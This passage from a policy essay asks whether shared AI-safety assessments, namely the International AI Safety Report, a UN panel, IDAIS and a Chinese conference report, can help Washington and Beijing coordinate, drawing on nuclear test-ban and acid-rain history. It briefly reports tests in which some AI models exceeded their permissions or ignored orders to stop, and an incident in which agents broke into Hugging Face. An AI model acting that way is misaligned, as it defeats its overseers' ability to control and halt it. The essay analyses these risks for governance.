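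Bengio and colleagues found that AI agents' autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure causes harm. The conference also reported tests in which some models exceeded their permissions or did not obey when a person told them to stop. If these results hold up, a person could step in promptly and still fail to stop an agent, which is a more serious problem than having too little time to react.

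These tests come from ForesightSafety Bench, which Zeng's institute in Beijing built. They are the kind of Chinese evidence that a text written mostly outside China could easily miss, and the Report's writers would do well to examine them. But because a co-lead's institute produced the results, outside laboratories should repeat the tests before anyone relies on them. The conference's writers could also draw on newer incidents, and they cite the attack on Hugging Face, which happened five months after the Report's latest edition.

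The conference's report cites the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report on cyberattacks, AI companions and how to classify risks, a sign that the Report has readers in China. It also cites a third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2026, which has a dedicated part on agents. The conference's report, to which Chinese companies and the think tank CAICT contributed, is one of the few public examples of Zeng promoting the Report's findings in China. Oddly, its references name the Expert Advisory Panel, on which Zeng sits, as the Report's author.

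### Who appoints, who approves and who is missing

| | The Report (2026) | UN Scientific Panel | IDAIS | World Internet Conference (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the authors | The chair; governments nominate only the advisory Panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The organisers invite participants | A programme of the conference's AI committee; no selection rules are known |
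| Who approves the text | The writing team, under the chair | The 40 members, by broad consensus | Each signatory | The writing group presents the analysis as its own |
| Chinese role | One nominee, one writer, two senior advisers | Two members; the government took part in the debate | Two of the four founders, and many signatories | A co-lead, all the writers and most of the companies |
| American role | The largest share of the work, but no nominee | Two members; the government voted against | One founder, and many signatories | No university or frontier developer |
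| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Benefits and risks, including rights, jobs and the environment | A few extreme risks at a time | Non-military frontier AI, and how prepared countries are |
| Policy demands | No | No, though some passages come close | Yes | Yes |

No government approves the text in any of the four columns. The UN Scientific Panel has the strongest official standing because 117 states voted for its members, but the members serve in a personal capacity and do not bind anyone. Chinese and American scientists work closely together only in the Report and IDAIS. They make up four of the UN panel's 40 members, and almost no American scientists take part in the World Internet Conference.

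### Reinforcement or a choice of texts

The hopeful view is that a finding is harder to dismiss when several bodies report it. A Chinese official who distrusts the Report as a British product can read much the same warning from a UN panel with two Chinese members or a conference led by China. The bodies can also divide the work, now that the Report leaves broader subjects to others such as the UN. One body may reach people another cannot, as the conference does with Chinese companies.

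Agreement between these bodies means less if they are not independent, and they overlap a good deal. Bengio chairs the Report, co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel and helped to found IDAIS. Zeng advises on the Report, signed three IDAIS statements and co-led the conference's report. Zhang is a senior adviser to the Report, a founder of IDAIS and a contributor to the conference's report. The UN report and the conference's report also both use METR's measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete, so if those measurements were wrong, both reports would be too. When the conference's report cites the London statement on pathogens, it repeats an opinion that some of the same people already held. The UN report adds the most because most of its 40 authors are from outside this group.

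The opposite worry is that each government will cite the body it prefers. Without misquoting anything, an official in Beijing who wants to talk about development can cite the UN report, and one who cares mainly about fraud and deepfakes can cite the conference's ranking. The American government, by contrast, has so far rejected the two bodies in which governments have a formal role. It withdrew from the Report's Panel and opposed the UN's, and has not adopted another body in their place.

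How selectively a government can cite these assessments depends on the question. All four bodies treat loss of control and misuse as real risks, so none of them would support a government that denied either. They differ on priorities: the signatories in London put cyberattacks first, the conference's report puts existing harms ahead of possible catastrophes, and the UN body's members place both beside inequality and human rights. An official could use the conference's ranking to justify postponing work on loss of control, but only by ignoring a later page of the same report, which calls for safeguards before anyone deploys a system whose failure might be irreversible.

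## Does shared science lead rivals to agree?

The case for the Report as a bridge between rival states has four premises:

1. Scientists from rival states can agree on an account of a risk.
2. Officials on both sides come to believe that account.
3. Shared belief makes coordinated action more likely.
4. None of this requires the states to belong to the same institutions or to exchange confidential data.

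Any of these can fail while the others hold. Political scientists have studied how experts influence governments, and rivals have tried to build policy on shared science before, on nuclear testing, acid rain and climate change.

### Experts who change what states want

Officials often don't know what their country's interest is in a technical matter. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) argued that they then turn to experts, whose explanation of the problem helps shape the state's goals. He called a network of such experts an epistemic community. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical goal to which they apply their expertise.

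The process starts with uncertainty, though officials often don't notice how little they understand until there is a crisis. They then ask for advice, and if experts in several countries give compatible advice, governments may redefine their interests in compatible ways. The experts' influence lasts longer if some of them get posts in ministries and international secretariats.

Haas also argued that politics tends to decide the matter when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into camps, and that the distribution of power between states limits what any network can achieve. In the same journal issue, John Ikenberry studied economic planning after the Second World War and concluded that experts could agree only in areas away from the main political fights. AI is close to the main fights between Washington and Beijing.

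The closest case to that of the Chinese scientists is nuclear arms control. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) argued that an American epistemic community played a key role in spreading the idea of arms control internationally. Its members belonged to several factions that found common ground against shared opponents, so such a community may not have to agree on everything. The community also began in one country. By analogy, Chinese scientists who brief their own leaders may do more for a joint understanding than the few who work on an international text.

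The Report's contributors are only partly an epistemic community. They share standards of evidence, but their mandate rules out policy recommendations and requires them to set out their disagreements. The scientists who sign the IDAIS statements fit Haas's definition much better, and Bengio, Yao and Zhang belong to both groups. If Haas is right, much of the Report's influence may come from keeping such people in contact and giving them something to show officials.

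Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observed that most research on such communities focuses narrowly on groups of scientists and relies on single case studies. Researchers who study one case may well choose one in which the experts mattered. The theory is therefore better at explaining how experts influence states than at predicting how often they do.

### Credible, relevant and legitimate

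Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, asked why governments act on some assessments and ignore others. They had expected the answer to lie mostly in the reports and their scientific credibility. After a first round of case studies they concluded that the process of making an assessment matters more than the document, and that users must regard it as three things:

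- **credible**, meaning that the science is sound;
- **relevant** (their word is "salient"), meaning that it bears on decisions the user has to make;
- **legitimate**, meaning that the process was fair and took account of the user's concerns.

An assessment seemed to need all three, and even then it could fail. Users also judge these qualities for themselves, so officials in London may find the process fair while officials in Beijing do not.

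The Report is probably credible to Chinese specialists, since the researchers at Fudan used its figures without complaint. The Chinese seat on the Panel adds to its legitimacy. Eckley (2001) found in *Designing effective assessments* that participation "on paper" was enough to make several assessments legitimate. The IPCC, for example, gained legitimacy in developing countries by making their scientists co-authors of every chapter, even though some did little to shape the text.

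Eckley reported that IPCC assessments had not been useful to decision-makers in India, and that people had to take part actively for an assessment to be relevant to their questions. By that standard, four contributors from mainland China are too few. The Report concentrates on frontier risks, which may also make it less useful to officials whose main task is to bring AI into every industry, though its material on agents should interest those drafting China's agent standard.

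Eckley warned that adding participants can make an assessment less credible if it includes so many interested parties that it looks political. The research also comes from environmental policy, where governments rarely see the subject of an assessment as a weapon.

### The Geneva experts of 1958

Nuclear testing is a harder case because the subject was a weapon. In the late 1950s the United States wanted a system for detecting secret tests before agreeing to a ban, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists design the system. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, replied that technical experts could not solve a political problem, but he accepted the proposal in May 1958.

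The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. Scientists from eight countries took part, although Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes it as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West. The experts thought that tests in the air or under water would be fairly easy to detect. Underground explosions were harder to identify because their seismic waves resemble those of small earthquakes. The experts had data from only one such explosion, an American test called Rainier with a force of 1.7 kilotons (1,700 tons of TNT).

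*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how the two sides reached a compromise. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650 posts. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land, which he thought would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a system based on Penney's proposal but did not settle who would decide on inspections. The West wanted an inspection for every suspicious event that remained unexplained, while the Soviet side wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member state.

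At first the governments acted on the science. The day after the conference, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty on the basis of the experts' report and to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. Talks began on 31 October, and the pause in testing that followed lasted until 1961.

The scientific agreement broke down much sooner. The United States had held more underground tests in October 1958. In January 1959 its negotiators told the Soviet side that the Geneva system could reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, rather than five. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, James Fisk, who had led the American experts, told officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than those from the Rainier test. American physicists had also calculated that a bomb exploded in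 a very large cavity might produce a signal up to 300 times weaker. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data.

When the scientists met again in November and December 1959, they split by nationality. Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, used the verbatim records to trace their arguments about which seismographs to trust, which readings to leave out and how to convert the force of an explosion into a seismic magnitude.

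| | American scientists | Soviet scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude M of an explosion of Y kilotons | M = 3.65 + log Y | M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y |
| Magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion | 3.65 | 4.2 |
| Earthquakes a year above that magnitude | 25,000 | 3,000 |

The 1958 conference had estimated 10,000 earthquakes. The two formulas give the same magnitude for an explosion of about 45 kilotons but diverge for smaller ones. The delegations therefore disagreed most about small explosions, which a country trying to cheat would choose.

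Barth found no evidence in the records that the scientists were following orders. Hans Bethe, who supported arms control, and Albert Latter, who opposed a test ban, both defended the theory about cavities. Nothing suggests that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. The data were uncertain enough for honest people to interpret them as suited their government.

Later measurements showed that both formulas were wrong. The relation seismologists reported in 1981 gives a typical one-kiloton explosion at the Nevada test site a magnitude of 3.92, about halfway between the two positions. For the main Soviet site, where the West most needed to detect tests, the figure is 4.45, higher than even the Soviet scientists had claimed. Richards and Zavales conclude that the network of 1958 would have far exceeded what people then thought a complete ban required. Yet in spring 1960, according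 to Time magazine, leading American experts unanimously told Congress that methods of concealing small explosions were improving faster than detection.

The talks collapsed in January 1962. The United States had asked for 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union had offered three. After the Cuban missile crisis that October, both governments tried again, and in August 1963 they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It has no inspection system, because each side expected to detect such tests with its own instruments. States carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades and did not agree on the text of a complete ban until 1996.

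Rival scientists can agree, but in this case they agreed most easily when little depended on the exact numbers. In the summer of 1959, American, British and Soviet scientists took less than three weeks to agree on how to detect nuclear tests far out in space, according to Time. Such tests were not yet feasible. Small underground explosions were harder to agree on because the answer would help determine how many foreign inspectors entered the Soviet Union.

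The Report's writers have not yet faced that kind of pressure, since no inspection or restriction depends on their wording. They might if Washington and Beijing took a threshold for "serious loss of control" from the Report and attached obligations to it. Richards and Zavales see a related mistake in the early test ban debates, when governments asked technical experts whether a monitoring system was good enough, which is ultimately a political question.

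### Acid rain across the Cold War divide

Sulphur from power stations and factories can fall as acid rain hundreds of kilometres away, often in another country. In 1979, Eastern and Western states signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution. Under a joint monitoring programme, national stations measured pollution, and centres in Oslo and Moscow calculated how much of each country's sulphur fell where. In 1985 many of the parties, including the Soviet Union, agreed to cut their sulphur emissions, or the amount that crossed their borders, by 30% by 1993. Britain, Poland and the United States did not join that agreement, so the split was not between East and West.

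This is the most encouraging of the three histories for anyone who hopes that shared measurements lead to shared action. But a government could meet the agreement's target by cutting only the pollution that blew abroad, so signing did not prove that it was worried about acid rain at home. Politics also made an agreement more likely, because the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had called for European cooperation on the environment in the mid-1970s, when both blocs were looking for safe subjects to discuss.

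Politics seems to explain much of what came later too. Clark and colleagues summarise a study by Stacy VanDeveer, who found that acid rain assessments gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe largely because the political context changed, not because the assessments did. The most obvious change was the end of communist rule, after which governments in the region sought closer ties with Western Europe.

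The scientists worked much closer to government than the Report's writers do. Eckley notes that many represented their governments or worked for regulators, and that scientific and political decisions were not clearly separated. Negotiators could use computer models to test policy options. One of these models came from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, which the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries had founded in 1972.

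East and West had shared membership and data, so none of this supports the premise that rivals can do without them. Rain was also easy to check, because a government that doubted its neighbour's figures could measure what fell on its own territory. With AI, a government can make its own measurements only on models whose weights are public.

### Line-by-line approval in the IPCC

Scientists write the chapters of IPCC reports, and governments, including China's, must then agree on every line of the summary for policymakers, but the chair of the International AI Safety Report decides its final text.

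Approval gives governments a stake in the result. A Chinese negotiator cannot easily dismiss a sentence that a Chinese delegation has accepted. Each delegation also has to study the draft before approving it, so at least some officials in every government that participates seriously read the findings. No comparable process makes a Chinese ministry read the Report.

Government approval takes time and sometimes removes content. In Berlin in April 2014, governments were approving a summary on how to limit emissions. Several developing countries objected to figures that showed emissions for groups of countries sorted by income. The figures were cut from the summary but stayed in the full report, where far fewer people would see them. The objectors had reason to fear that others would use the groups to assign obligations. The dispute, like the one in Geneva in 1959, began over facts that could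 help decide who had to give something up.

The Report's findings about open-weight models would be an obvious target for softening, because they bear directly on Chinese developers. The IPCC's rule would let the Chinese government hold out for vaguer wording, whereas the Report's rule lets Bengio keep the clear wording, though the government can then ignore it.

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a compromise for the UN panel before it existed. A council of 40 states would approve the yearly report. Any member could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority. This would be faster than consensus, and no single government could block the text. But the other members could also outvote the United States or China, and a text that either country had voted against would do little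 to help the two reach a joint understanding.

The UN did not give governments that role. Morse and colleagues also warned that excluding leading AI countries would significantly undermine such a body's credibility and legitimacy. The Report now has this problem with the American government, although that government chose to leave rather than being excluded.

Governments can accept the same account of warming and still disagree about who should pay to limit it. The Chinese and American governments approved IPCC summaries for decades and both joined the Paris Agreement, but global emissions continued to rise, and the United States has since left the agreement.

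### Unpublished evidence and distrust

The Report's writers can use only published evidence, but the most alarming results may be secret. Morse and colleagues write that people in industry have "unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks". A joint understanding that leaves out the best evidence could be wrong, or each side could privately think it is wrong.

But governments don't need the newest result to learn that a type of danger exists. By 1962 scientists could measure radioactivity from atmospheric nuclear tests around the world, and support for banning those tests grew. The argument about small underground tests depended on data that one side had produced and the other distrusted. Public evidence will probably lead Washington and Beijing to agree that AI agents can escape human control, but neither can use it to determine whether a particular unreleased model in the other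 country can do so. They would need joint testing or some other form of access to find out, so the fourth premise holds for recognising a danger but fails for checking compliance.

A more basic difficulty is that rivals may accept each other's facts but still distrust each other's intentions. Clark and colleagues describe a sceptical school of thought in international relations, which holds that officials assume other governments spread information to gain an advantage. Soviet negotiators reacted to the cavity theory with this kind of suspicion. They asked why a country serious about an agreement would spend money on finding ways around it. Bethe recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned" that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on such a scale.

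American suspicion had some basis. A panel under Bethe, who himself wanted a test ban, concluded in 1962 that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary research for their latest tests during the testing pause. Today there is also Chinese suspicion of the United States, as in China Daily's reaction to American calls for a slower pace.

Reducing some risks requires less trust between rivals than reducing others. A government that thinks its own developers could lose control of an AI system has a reason to prevent this whatever its rival intends, and it has a similar reason to keep weapons expertise away from terrorists. Rivals can also choose limits that each can check alone, as they did when they banned atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963. This will be harder with AI, because debris from a nuclear test drifts across borders, while a training run leaves much fainter traces outside the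 data centre. Research on how outsiders could verify limits on AI would therefore be especially useful to two governments that don't trust each other, and the Report can review it without recommending any limit.

### Could a shared belief speed up a race?

An official who reads that AI is becoming very powerful may conclude that whoever builds it could cause a disaster, and that whoever builds it first could gain a great advantage. If officials in both countries act on the second conclusion, their shared belief will make them compete harder.

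Suppose falling behind would do a country harm D, a disaster would do it harm L, and joining the race would add q to the probability of disaster. Racing looks worthwhile as long as q × L is smaller than D. If a disaster is 100 times as bad as falling behind, the government should hold back once its racing adds more than one percentage point to the risk. If it thinks the added risk is half a point, it will race.

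Officials don't reason this neatly, and the calculation leaves out the possibility of a deal. But if an assessment convinces them only that AI is powerful, it raises D and encourages a race. Convincing them of the danger raises q and discourages racing. Experts also disagree about loss of control, so an official in either capital can choose an estimate low enough to justify going faster.

Nuclear history gives this objection some support. Both governments understood well how powerful the weapons were, yet states tested more of them in 1962 than in any other year. In 1963 the two governments gave up only the tests that spread fallout over their own populations. Richards and Zavales add that American strategy was moving away from very large warheads at the time, which reduced the need for atmospheric tests (a lower D in the calculation).

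However, officials in Washington and Beijing already know that AI is powerful. Developers advertise it every week, and both governments were competing before the first edition of the Report came out. Officials are less likely to hear from companies selling AI that safeguards fail and that developers don't fully understand their own models. The Report therefore probably raises their estimate of the danger more than their estimate of what they could gain from AI. I would be less confident of this for a government that had paid little attention to AI before.

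### A yearly text in a fast field

The 1958 experts' report was out of date within five months, in a field that moved far more slowly than AI. Bengio told the news site Transformer in February 2026 that several concerns had been only theoretical until the past year. The two Key Updates of 2025 shortened the wait between editions but did not remove it. Morse and colleagues recommended that the UN body publish reports from its working groups every six months and special reports when something urgent came up.

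The harm from a delay depends on how governments use the text. Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet experts, treated the 1958 report as binding and dismissed the new American data as "views". He had a strong motive, because his government wanted a treaty based on that report. The International AI Safety Report does not bind any government, so its writers can correct a finding in the next edition without seeming to break a promise. A general account of how people could lose control of AI agents will also stay useful longer than a figure for how well today's agents perform. If negotiators write such a figure into an agreement, they will need a way to revise it.

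### Coordination without a treaty

In the interview with Transformer, Bengio said that coordination "can be informal" and that summits like the one in India help, though he did not expect that summit to produce a treaty. Speaking as a researcher and not as the Report's chair, he said that an international agreement is in the "rational interest" of various countries, because each wants the others to follow some rules. He compared this to the way states have managed nuclear risks.

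The pause in nuclear testing supports his point about informality, but it also shows the danger. The three nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty, and the pause lasted almost three years. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, it had obviously been preparing for some time. The American laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable, in case this looked like a plan to break the pause. The side that kept to the understanding more strictly was therefore worse off when it ended. Each country has a real interest in having rules, but may do better still if only the other follows them.

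The two governments had shared an interest in avoiding nuclear war for years before 1963, but it took the missile crisis to make them act. This fits Haas's view that officials often seek help from experts only after a shock. Trump and Xi agreed on their channel for AI incidents about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which fits the pattern, although the timing alone does not prove a connection. After a worse incident, officials in Washington and Beijing would have little time to work out what had happened and what to ask of each other. This would be easier if their advisers had already read the same description of the problem.
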